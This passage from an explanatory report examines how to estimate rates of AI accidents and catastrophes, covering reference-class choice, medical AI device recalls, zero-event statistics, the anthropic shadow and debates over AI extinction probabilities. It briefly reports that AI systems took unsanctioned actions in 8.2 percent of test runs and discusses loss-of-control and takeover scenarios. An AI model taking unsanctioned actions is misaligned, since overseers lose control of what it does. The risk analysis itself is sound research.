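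Disclosure is selective as well as late. A company has more reason to announce an accident if a victim is likely to do so first, so the public record probably overrepresents accidents that affected outsiders. Under new laws, regulators may learn about many more accidents without the public record becoming much more complete. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act doesn't require authorities to combine or publish the incident reports they receive. California's reporting law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only the most serious incidents at a few developers and don't require public disclosure.

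Better disclosure would still not show how often accidents happen unless companies also reported how many comparable tests they had run. Three intrusions would suggest a serious problem with how a company isolates its models if they occurred in 1,000 tests, but a rare failure if they occurred in 10 million. The harm to the three organizations would be the same in either case.

### When last year's rate no longer applies

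An estimate from AI's own record still relies on premise 2, because it assumes that future AI systems will resemble the ones that produced the record. Developers change their products so often that this assumption can fail within a year. In the chatbot example, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that about 60 percent of responses were bad through July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October, as OpenAI replaced and then updated its default model. The 2025 average of 33 percent is about four times the rate at the end of the year, so using it to predict 2026 would probably have overstated the danger from chatbots.

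An old accident rate can also become too low when a system changes. A chatbot that only writes text can't delete a customer's files, but it may be able to after an update that connects it to the customer's computer. The product's earlier record would contain no such accidents. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to assume that a system named in 2022 is technically the same as one with the same name in 2026.

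Analysts who use data from only the latest version have fewer uses from which to estimate an accident rate. This matters little for frequent harms in popular products. If an accident happens once in a million uses and people use a product 100 million times a week, about 100 accidents will occur in the first week, enough for a fairly precise estimate if somebody records them. But if companies run a specialized AI agent only 100,000 times before its developer replaces it, the same accident rate gives about a 90 percent chance of no accidents. Even a version ten times as dangerous would have about a 37 percent chance of causing none.

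## Choosing a reference class and what the choice does to the estimate

When an AI product is too new to have an accident record, anyone estimating its risk has to use the rate of harm from other cases. A hypothetical example is an AI tool that reads hospital records and drafts a list of the medicines each patient should take at home, which a doctor then checks. If the tool leaves out a blood thinner and the doctor doesn't notice, the patient could have a stroke. The tool is an AI product, a piece of medical software and a change to hospital care, and each of these classes has a different rate of harm.

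### One case in many classes

The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, so John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, can't tell from them whether he should go.

In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) say the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither class contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other. Data can show how often an outcome occurs in a group, but not its probability for one particular member.

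Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only the definition of probability as frequency but also versions of the other main interpretations, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. He suggests treating every probability as conditional. On this view, the medication tool has one probability of causing harm given that it is medical software and another given that nobody has tested it on patients, and neither is *the* probability. Hájek accepts that this leaves a practical question open, because the hospital still has to decide which probability to act on.

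### Reichenbach's rule and where it fails

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 using the narrowest reference class for which adequate statistics are available. Loui (1986), in *Computing Reference Classes*, gives a baseball example. A fan wants to know the chance that the New York Mets will win a home game in which Dwight Gooden pitches and Keith Hernandez bats. The fan knows how often the team wins at home and how often it wins at home with Gooden pitching, but has no figures for Hernandez. Under Reichenbach's rule, the fan should use the record for home games with Gooden pitching.

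A reference class needs adequate statistics because the narrowest class contains only the case itself, and very small classes are almost as unhelpful. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8 percent). These included two of the six implanted devices, or 33 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from about 4 to 78 percent.

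Reichenbach's rule fails when two narrow classes conflict. Suppose the medication tool is standalone software and its developer never ran a clinical performance study. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 2.1 percent of standalone software products (14 of 664) but 7.8 percent of devices without such a study (17 of 218). Neither class contains the other. The paper doesn't give a rate for products in both classes, and its published totals are compatible with any rate from 0 to 100 percent.

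Reichenbach thought people in this position should draw no conclusion until they had data on the overlap. The philosopher Henry Kyburg similarly held, as Loui explains, that when two classes give different estimates and neither is narrower, the analyst can use neither and should look for another class. This cautious advice doesn't help a hospital that has to decide this month whether to buy the tool.

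Knowing how reference classes overlap can settle a conflict between them. Roth and Tolbert discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if we class him as a spectator, 10 percent as a scout and 33 percent as a Canadian. The numbers are enough to resolve this conflict, though the example is meant to show one that can't be resolved. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would be eleven people if the groups didn't overlap, but only ten people paid, so Alfred, the only person in both groups, must have paid.

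Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that people can often reach a reasonable conclusion without data on the overlap. If the two classes have rates *r*₁ and *r*₂, Thorn's formula is:

combined rate = *r*₁*r*₂ / (*r*₁*r*₂ + (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂))

In Thorn's example, Robert lives in a south-facing apartment, where 60 percent of residents own cars, and on the third floor, where 40 percent do. The formula gives a 50 percent chance that Robert owns a car. But for the medication tool it gives about 0.18 percent, far below the rate in either class.

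That is hard to believe, since a device without a clinical study is more likely than average to be recalled. The formula goes wrong here because it makes 50 percent the neutral point, so any two rates below 50 percent reinforce each other. Comparing each class with the overall rate avoids this:

combined odds = odds in class 1 × odds in class 2 / overall odds

With an overall rate of 4.8 percent, the result is about 3.5 percent, between the two class rates. This calculation assumes that standalone software is as likely as other products to lack a clinical study, both among recalled devices and among the others. Ren and colleagues had too few recalls to analyze such interactions.

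### The rates side by side

The table lists rates from medicine, social programs, chemicals and AI. Here a deployment means one hospital adopting the medication tool. The last column is the rate multiplied by 1,000, on the assumption that each deployment has the same chance of harm as a member of the reference class.

| Study or source | Reference class | Unit | What counts as harm | Rate | Expected harms per 1,000 deployments |
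|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | New US drugs | Drug | Withdrawal for safety | 1.35% | 14 |
| Downing and colleagues | New US drugs | Drug | Withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | 32% | 320 |
| Howick and colleagues | Treatments in Cochrane reviews | Treatment | Statistically significant harm | 8.1% | 81 |
| Bates and colleagues | Hospital care | Admission | Preventable and serious adverse event | 1% | 10 |
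| Bates and colleagues | Hospital care | Admission | Any adverse event | 23.6% | 236 |
| Welsh and Rocque | Crime prevention programs | Study | Participants did significantly worse | 3.8% | 38 |
| ECHA | Registered EU chemicals | Substance | Official listing as a very high concern | 1.2% | 12 |
| Fung and colleagues | Chemicals tested because of production or exposure | Chemical | Cancer in both rats and mice | 6.8% | 68 |
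| Fung and colleagues | All tested chemicals | Chemical | Cancer in at least one group of animals | 52% | 520 |
| Ren and colleagues | AI medical devices | Device | Recall | 4.8% | 48 |
| UK AI Security Institute | AI systems in tests | Test run | Unsanctioned action | 8.2% | 82 |

The highest estimate is 52 times the lowest. Some of the conversions are also much less meaningful than others, because a deployment is more like a drug than a single admission or test run. A hospital that adopts the tool will use it on thousands of patients. If the tool seriously harmed only 1 in 10,000 patients, a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would expect two such harms annually, and 1,000 hospitals would expect 2,000.

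Evidence about similar AI tools has the same problem with units. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), a paper on medication lists drafted by language models, cites Asgari and colleagues' study of 12,999 sentences from AI clinical notes, which found rates of 1.47 percent for invented information and 3.45 percent for omissions. If errors were spread evenly and independently, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26 percent chance of at least one invention. But these are errors in drafts, and the study doesn't show how many would get past a doctor and injure someone.

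*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a clinical trial that looks much more reassuring. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with access to AI made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, and the researchers detected no case in which AI advice caused harm. But if half of the visits involved AI, that result is still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 1 in 6,600 visits, or about six harms a year at a hospital with 40,000 annual visits. Finding no harm in a large trial therefore doesn't show that most deployments will be free of accidents, although the tool might still prevent more harm than it causes. The same evaluation cites a review of AI in medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting.

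### How much the definition of harm matters

Much of the spread in the table comes from how harm is defined, not from the choice of class. Four of the groups studied have both a strict and a broad measure of harm, so we can change the definition while holding the class fixed.

| Group | Strict measure | Rate | Broad measure | Rate | Broad rate divided by strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 222 new US drugs | Withdrawal for safety | 1.35% | Any postmarket safety event | 32% | 24 |
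| 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval | Withdrawal for safety | 3.8% | Any safety action | 69% | 18 |
| 2,809 hospital admissions | Preventable and serious event | 1% | Any adverse event | 23.6% | 24 |
| 400 tested chemicals | Known or probable human carcinogen | 3.8% | Cancer in at least one group of animals | 52% | 14 |

Changing the definition of harm within a group changes the rate by a factor of 14 to 24. Changing the group changes the rate by a factor of about 4 under the strict measures and about 3 under the broad ones. The comparison is rough, because withdrawing a drug and injuring a patient are not equally strict tests. Still, two people who disagree about whether the medication tool is more like a drug or a hospital stay would probably do better to agree first on what they mean by harm.

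The length of follow-up is also part of a reference class's definition. Entwistle and colleagues cite an estimate that a new drug has a 20 percent chance of a boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years, and a finding that half of new boxed warnings came within seven years. For one typical kind of AI device without a clinical study, Ren and colleagues estimate a 0.42 percent chance of recall within 30 days and a 4.91 percent chance within a year, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 17 percent for the one-year figure.

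Even studies of nearly the same devices can disagree. Ren's recall rate of 4.8 percent is lower than the 6.3 percent that Lee, Kramer and colleagues found in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Lee's data ran only about three months longer, so differences in how the researchers matched devices to recalls probably explain much of the gap. Lee and colleagues also estimated that 3.4 percent of devices were recalled within one year of authorization and 8.2 percent within five. A hospital that plans to use the tool for five years should start from an estimate closer to the second figure.

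### Combining the class rate with the tool's own record

The borrowed rate should matter less as the tool builds up a record of its own. A simple way to combine the two is to treat the class rate as if it came from a certain number of earlier deployments of the tool. If the class rate is *r*, its weight is *m* deployments, and the tool has caused *x* harms in *n* real deployments, then:

estimated rate = (*m* × *r* + *x*) / (*m* + *n*)

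For example, if a class rate of 4 percent is given the weight of 50 deployments, it counts as 2 harms in 50 deployments. If the tool then causes harm in 2 of its first 10 deployments, the estimate is (2 + 2)/(50 + 10), or 6.7 percent. The rate from the tool's own record is 20 percent, but ten deployments are too few to outweigh the class.

The next table shows what happens if the tool keeps causing harm in 20 percent of deployments. The class rate has a weight of 50 throughout.

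| Class rate | No deployments yet | 2 harms in 10 | 20 harms in 100 | 200 harms in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35% | 1.35% | 4.5% | 13.8% | 19.1% |
| 4% | 4% | 6.7% | 14.7% | 19.2% |
| 32% | 32% | 30% | 24% | 20.6% |

The choice of reference class changes the estimate by a factor of 24 before anyone has used the tool, but hardly changes it after 1,000 deployments. So the choice matters most for new products, and for harms so rare that even a long record contains few of them.

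Choosing *m* requires judging how closely the members of the class resemble each other and the new tool. Setting it to the number of cases in the class, such as Ren's 903 devices, would be a mistake, because a larger class only makes the estimate of the average rate more precise. In the standard statistical model behind the formula, a class rate of 4 percent and an *m* of 50 mean that the true rates of individual tools typically differ from 4 percent by about 2.7 percentage points. If they typically differed by 8 points, *m* should be only about 5, and two harms in ten deployments would give an estimate of 14.7 percent.

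The formula also requires both datasets to use the same unit and the same definition of harm. A rate of drug withdrawals can't be combined with a count of patients who received the wrong dose. The count of ten deployments must also be complete. If it includes only hospitals that investigated the tool after a complaint, the selection effects that distort lists of famous disasters will distort this estimate too.

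### Adjusting for differences between AI and the class

Most reference classes differ from AI in ways that affect accidents, so analysts often adjust the accident rate they take from the class. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that historical patterns of risk are not enough to assess AI risk, partly because AI systems can act outside their intended contexts with greater speed, scale and sophistication than most engineered systems. They want analysts to also trace how a particular system could cause harm, as engineers do for nuclear power plants.

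Identical copies can fail together. Suppose each version of the medication tool has a 4 percent chance of a fault that harms someone at every hospital using it. If 1,000 hospitals use the same version, the expected number of hospitals with a harm is 40, the same as if each had an independent 4 percent chance. With independent failures, the number would nearly always be between about 28 and 52. With one shared version, there is a 96 percent chance of no harm and a 4 percent chance of harm at all 1,000 hospitals. Shared faults leave the average unchanged but make a very large accident far more likely. They also weaken the evidence from a good record, because ten hospitals that run the same version without trouble are closer to one test than to ten.

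The accident rate per deployment rises with scale even if each use is no more dangerous. If 1 in 100,000 lists injures a patient, a hospital that produces 5,000 lists a year has about a 5 percent chance of at least one injury, while one that produces 50,000 has about a 39 percent chance. Speed makes each accident worse. A clerk who misunderstands a dosing rule might affect a few patients before a colleague notices, but the tool could repeat the same mistake across many hospitals in an afternoon. More frequent use can also expose a fault sooner, which offsets part of the increase in risk.

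Reversibility usually reduces harm. A doctor can correct a draft before the patient leaves, and the hospital can go back to an earlier version of the software. But these steps help only after somebody notices the problem, and they can't undo a stroke. Easy fixes can also make the reference class's rate misleading. Lee and colleagues excluded software updates that companies had not labeled as recalls, so faults fixed this way would not appear in their 6.3 percent figure.

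How to adjust a harm rate for prior testing depends on which reference class supplied it. Approved drugs have been through clinical trials, so a rate taken from them needs to be raised for a tool that hasn't been through similar testing. AI medical devices mostly haven't had comparable tests. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* explains that the FDA's usual route for these devices requires only that a product be substantially equivalent to an existing one, and that the overwhelming majority of the devices have no linked study that followed patients' outcomes.

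Lee and colleagues found that the odds of recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. Applying that to a class rate of 4 percent gives about 10 percent. But the adjustment is too large if the class already includes many untested devices. In Ren's data, 398 of the 903 devices had no clinical performance study or no information about one, so the average already reflects much of the risk from missing tests. Replacing the 4.8 percent average with the 7.8 percent rate for devices without a study is a smaller correction that avoids counting the same problem twice.

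Adjustments to the class rate compound quickly. Five adjustments that each doubled the odds of harm would raise a class rate of 4 percent to about 57 percent, and five that each halved the odds would lower it to about 0.1 percent. An analyst who can choose the size of every adjustment can therefore get almost any estimate, and the class rate then adds little. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating AI risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when historical data are scarce. That level of precision seems about right for the medication tool before its first deployment.

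### Evidence for reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting means predicting an outcome from the results of similar past cases, before considering the details of the new one. Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 paper illustrates it with Kahneman's experience on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall how similar teams had done. About 40 percent had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had known about the other teams but had not used them in his own forecast.

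Data on construction projects show a similar pattern. In a 2002 study, Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimates in almost nine out of ten projects. The average overrun was about 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. A planner who expects a railway to cost $100 million could therefore raise the forecast to $145 million without knowing what will go wrong.

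These findings are good evidence that people neglect past cases and plan too optimistically. Developers of AI tools may well make the same mistake about accidents. But the transport projects suit the method much better than AI accidents do. Each project had a forecast written in advance and a final cost, and a new railway closely resembles earlier railways. Flyvbjerg's data don't show that an analyst could forecast accidents with hospital software well from the record of drugs or crime prevention programs.

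### Reference class tennis

Critics object that people can pick whichever reference class gives the answer they want. Someone who thinks the medication tool is safe compares it with drugs that left the market and gets an estimate of 14 harms per 1,000 deployments. An opponent compares it with hospital admissions and gets 236. The first person then switches to registered chemicals and gets 12. Critics call this "reference class tennis" because neither side ever has to concede.

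Part of the remedy is to choose the class and define harm before looking at the rates, and to publish the results for the rejected classes too. Agreeing on the definition would shorten this dispute, because the figure of 236 counts any adverse event, while the comparable figure for preventable and serious events is 10.

Roth and Tolbert offer a stronger reply for people who make many predictions. They argue that if two forecasting models often disagree substantially, the cases on which they disagree form a reference class, and the results in that class will count against at least one model. Suppose one analyst predicts recalls from the rate for standalone software and another from the rate for devices without a clinical study. For 300 products that belong to both classes, the first analyst expects about 6 recalls and the second about 23. Following those products should show which analyst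 is further off. The analysts would then be collecting data on the overlap, as Reichenbach advised.

The test works only if there are many similar products and the analysts can wait for the results. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for a prediction about a single case. It also remains if developers change their products so much that the results are out of date when they arrive.

### Kokotajlo's case against the "outside view"

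Some arguments that appeal to past cases don't use a reference class. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people should stop using the phrase "outside view". The phrase originally meant reference class forecasting, but he found people applying it to trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several methods and distrust of claims that sound strange. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class.

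Kokotajlo thinks all of these methods have their place, but he objects that research supporting one of them makes the others look equally well supported. Someone who says that "on the outside view" the medication tool is probably safe may have checked the records of 903 devices, or may simply find talk of AI accidents far-fetched. Flyvbjerg's data support something like the first method but not the second. Kokotajlo also objects to the habit of averaging an "outside" estimate and an "inside" estimate by intuition, which he says the research on good forecasters does not recommend.

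He also distinguishes reference classes from analogies, crediting the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with the point that a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance. By that standard, AI medical devices are a plausible reference class for the medication tool, while chemicals and crime prevention programs are analogies. Analogies can still suggest what might go wrong, but their rates should get a low *m* in the combining formula.

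A defender of the phrase can reply that most speakers make clear which method they mean, and that a general term for reasoning from other cases is useful because people do too little of it. Kokotajlo's 20 percent is an impression from his own conversations, so the confusion may be less common elsewhere. Banning the phrase might not change much, since people could call the same loose reasoning "reference class forecasting". But that name at least makes it natural to ask which class they used and why they chose it.

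## Estimating AI catastrophes that have never happened

A hospital that uses an AI tool for long enough can learn how often the tool harms patients, but nobody can learn the rate of AI catastrophes this way because none has happened. No AI accident has killed a million people. Extinction would count as an AI accident if an AI system caused it and nobody intended it. A count of zero rules out some rates, but analysts who start from it have reached very different estimates.

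### What a count of zero rules out

Suppose *n* independent cases pass without a catastrophe. If each case had a probability *p* of causing one, the chance of seeing none was (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit for *p* at the value that makes this chance 5 percent. For more than about 30 cases, that limit is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three. By this standard, a hundred cases without a catastrophe rule out rates above about 3 percent, but they are compatible with a rate of zero.

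A period without a catastrophe has to be very long to rule out small risks. Five years of widespread AI use without one rule out only yearly rates above about 45 percent, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years. Counting uses instead of years makes the upper limit on risk look more reassuring than it is. If people used AI 10 billion times without a catastrophe, the limit would be 3 in 10 billion per use, but the next 10 billion uses could still bring three catastrophes.

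Analysts who want a single estimate instead of an upper limit can use a formula named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys:

estimated rate = 1/(2 + 2*n*)

This is the formula that combined a class rate with the medication tool's own record, here with a starting rate of 50 percent weighted as one case.

Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys estimate to human extinction. He searched a timeline of historic inventions for those that could plausibly have seemed to threaten extinction, and counted them in three ways. The table gives the chance of extinction within ten years of a new threatening invention. The numbers of cases are derived from his percentages, and the 95 percent limits use the exact calculation behind the rule of three.

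| How he counted threatening inventions | Cases | Jeffreys estimate | Upper limit (95%) | Upper limit (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct categories of invention | 10 | 4.5% | 26% | 37% |
| Individual inventions | 91 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Past inventions, at the share of today's emerging technologies that seem threatening | about 7.5 | 5.9% | 33% | 46% |

The highest estimate is about eleven times the lowest, although all three are based on the same fact, that no invention has caused human extinction. Hindsight may also raise the estimate, because an analyst who knows that an invention turned out safe may struggle to see why anyone would have feared it and leave it out of the count.

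The starting rate matters even more. If the analyst starts from 1 percent instead of 50 percent, and still gives the starting rate the weight of one case, ten categories without an extinction give an estimate of 0.09 percent instead of 4.5 percent. New cases would soon correct a bad starting rate for a common harm, but ten cases without an extinction can't show which of these two rates was better. Freitas-Groff expects his estimates from past inventions to be too high, partly because they ignore humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

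### From new species to asteroids

Freitas-Groff's most alarming reference class treats superhuman AI as a newly dominant species. According to one source he cites, 67 percent of the genera (groups of related species) of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. But he knows of no other ape whose arrival had such an effect. Averaging over the four genera of great apes lowers the figure to 16.8 percent, and over all 72 genera of primates to 0.9 percent. He also includes mammals that invaded islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.6 percentage points.

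He then had to decide how quickly AI would act. Humans caused almost no extinctions in their first fifty years, so an AI that changed the world at the same pace would also cause almost none in that time. But an AI might perform as many computations in fifty years as humans have in their whole history, and could perhaps do as much damage. He gave weight to both assumptions.

Known extinction threats, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons, are at the other extreme. Freitas-Groff thinks the rates for these threats are probably too low for AI, because an accident is unlikely to kill everyone unless something is pursuing a goal. The next table gives his estimates for the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

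| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Past threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Weighted average across his classes | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The arithmetic mean for newly dominant species is more than 1,200 times the mean for known threats. Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable ways of combining the classes give estimates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would control are higher, between 5 and 60 percent, though some of that control might not harm people.

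Using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean changes the overall figure by a factor of more than 100. The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, while the geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root. For estimates of 10 percent and 0.001 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean is 0.1 percent. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so zeros were replaced with the next-lowest estimate when calculating it. That replacement is why the geometric mean for AI systems is higher than the arithmetic mean.

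The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the estimates is right and each is equally likely to be that one. The geometric mean makes more sense if every estimate approximates the same number but is off by some unknown factor. Rival reference classes seem closer to the first situation, since AI may or may not resemble a new species in the ways that matter. If so, giving the new-species class even a 1 percent chance of being the right comparison, and otherwise relying on known threats, produces an estimate of 0.07 percent, about 13 times the figure for known threats alone.

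Anyone can use the same arithmetic to raise the estimate by proposing a frightening reference class and giving it a 1 percent weight, so the weight needs to be justified. Freitas-Groff sets his weights by intuition and gives the most to newly dominant species. His exercise is probably more useful for showing what a high estimate depends on than for the averages it produces.

### When a few events do most of the harm

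A short record is especially misleading when the harm has a heavy tail, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total. Suppose small AI accidents kill 10 people every year, and each year also has a 1 percent chance of an accident that kills 10,000. The long-run average is 110 deaths a year. But a 20-year record has an 82 percent chance of containing no large accident, in which case its average is only 10 deaths a year. If it does contain one, its average is at least 510, which is far too high. Most estimates based on 20-year records will therefore be too low, even though the average over all possible records is correct.

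The record is also too short to tell how heavy the tail is. Freitas-Groff fitted several standard curves to death counts in the AI Incident Database and used them to estimate the yearly chance that AI would kill 8 billion people. A normal distribution, or bell curve, gave practically zero. A Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, gave between about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on which victims he counted.

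He warns that none of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, which is unsurprising with at most a few dozen fatal incidents. One result was absurd because it gave AI as a whole a higher chance of killing everyone in a single year than all AI companies had over their lifetimes. The estimates depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

Other kinds of catastrophe provide more evidence about rare, extreme events. Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 17 events that each killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Since 1500, events that killed at least 10 percent have been about a tenth as common, with roughly a 0.2 percent chance of one each year. If that pattern holds, these larger events account for about half of the deaths from all these catastrophes, but a fifty-year record has about a 90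 percent chance of containing none of them.

Missing records affect this list too. Steinhardt found that recorded catastrophes became more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines did, although better technology should have made them rarer, so he suspects that people recorded more of them. The choice of period also matters, since the list includes nine famines that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century and only one in the second half.

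No technology directly caused any catastrophe on the list, which Steinhardt counts as a reason to expect less danger from AI. But he also thinks that AI resembles things that did cause catastrophes. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, as a new disease can, and AI systems may learn to coordinate as armies do. From history alone, he estimates a 5 percent chance of an event that kills 10 percent of humanity in the next 25 years, and he adds 10 percentage points for AI. Two-thirds of his 15 percent total therefore comes from his judgment about AI.

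Extending his pattern to events that kill 100 percent of humanity would give extinction a yearly chance of 0.02 percent. This can't be right for the past, because humanity would then have had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of surviving for 200,000 years. The pattern must fail somewhere below 100 percent, perhaps because scattered survivors are hard to kill.

### The anthropic shadow

One argument uses humanity's survival as evidence that extinction is unlikely. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) object that no observers can find their own extinction in their past. We can observe only from a planet where observers survived, just as Wald could examine only the bombers that returned.

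Ćirković and colleagues' main example is a volcanic eruption so large that humanity has only a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of striking an inhabited planet in a given period. Of 200 planets, 100 have an eruption, and people survive on 10 of those. People then remain on 110 planets, and only 10 of them, or 9.1 percent, have an eruption in their past. The true rate of 50 percent is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one on record, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records deserve no confidence as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone.

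In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at high energy, could not destroy the Earth, because more energetic natural collisions had struck it for 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues object that people would observe a surviving Earth however common such disasters were. They prefer an estimate based on when planets formed, which limits natural disasters of this kind to fewer than one in a billion years.

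Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation behind the figure of 5.5 but argues that it leaves out half the evidence. Survivors see unusually few eruptions in their record, but their long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel out. An example with two kinds of planets illustrates this. As before, people have a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption.

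| | Dangerous planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of an eruption in each period | 50% | 9.1% |
| Planets still inhabited after 22 periods | about 2 | about 153,000 |
| Inhabited planets with exactly two past eruptions | fewer than 1 | about 2,800 |

Survivors on a dangerous planet typically find two eruptions in 22 periods, a rate of 9.1 percent, and so underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. But hardly any such survivors exist, so people who find two eruptions in their past almost certainly live on a calm planet, where 9.1 percent is the true rate.

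Thomas compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians who eat this way learns little from finding that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. If the researcher had instead picked a complete cohort of ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas claims only that the impossibility of observing a death doesn't determine what we can learn from survival, not that humanity's situation exactly matches either study.

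Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's geology from a safe distance. The Martian could have discovered that everyone on Earth had died, so the shadow doesn't affect her, and she can treat the eruptions like a series of coin tosses. People on Earth have essentially the same evidence, so they should reach the same conclusion. This argument assumes that people should reason normally about chances even when the outcome determines how many observers exist, an assumption Thomas expects to be controversial.

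If Thomas is right, humanity's survival is good evidence that natural extinction is rare, but it is weak evidence about AI, which has been in wide use for only a tiny part of that time. Ćirković and colleagues likewise say that we can generally learn little from deep history about hazards that people create. The dispute matters more when the reference class is past inventions. On Thomas's view, surviving ten threatening inventions counts as ten ordinary cases without a catastrophe, whereas an anthropic shadow would make those cases less reassuring. Either way, the ten cases don't show what an eleventh invention of a different kind would do.

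### Whether to put a number on AI extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use estimates of AI extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that such forecasts can't rest on past cases, an established theory or the forecaster's track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some estimates of events that have never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Small AI accidents are common too, but nobody has a comparable theory connecting their number to the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss animal extinctions, the industrial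 revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes because none of them bears on whether anyone will build such a system or lose control of it.

Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ greatly. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting other events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent for the AI experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Months of debate changed few minds, even though participants were paid for persuading others. The tournament took place before the release of GPT-4, so its figures are not a guide to what forecasters think now.

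Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a track record can't show who is right about very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one of whom never reports less than 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet showing that the other is better would take something like a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The first rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to choose the high end of their range.

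Defenders of such probabilities often argue that the alternatives are worse. A policymaker who calls the risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but nobody can tell whether the word means 1 percent or one in a million. Numbers also let people record how their views change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Press commentators in those weeks disagreed about whether Russia would invade.

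Defenders also point out that people who disagree about extinction can make predictions about earlier events. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10 percent. The first also sees a 1 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day within five years, and the second sees an 80 percent chance. Such an attack would favor the second person's view of AI by 80 to 1, while five years without one would favor the first person's by about 5 to 1.

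Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, but they doubt that skill at making them carries over to forecasting extinction. They would not believe a successful election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land, and they think AI extinction is similarly remote from anything forecasters have predicted before. The comparison seems too strong for forecasters with a good record on AI accidents, since a loss of control would probably develop from systems and failures like those they had studied. But a forecaster could correctly predict a power cut and still misjudge the probability of such failures killing everyone by a factor of a thousand.

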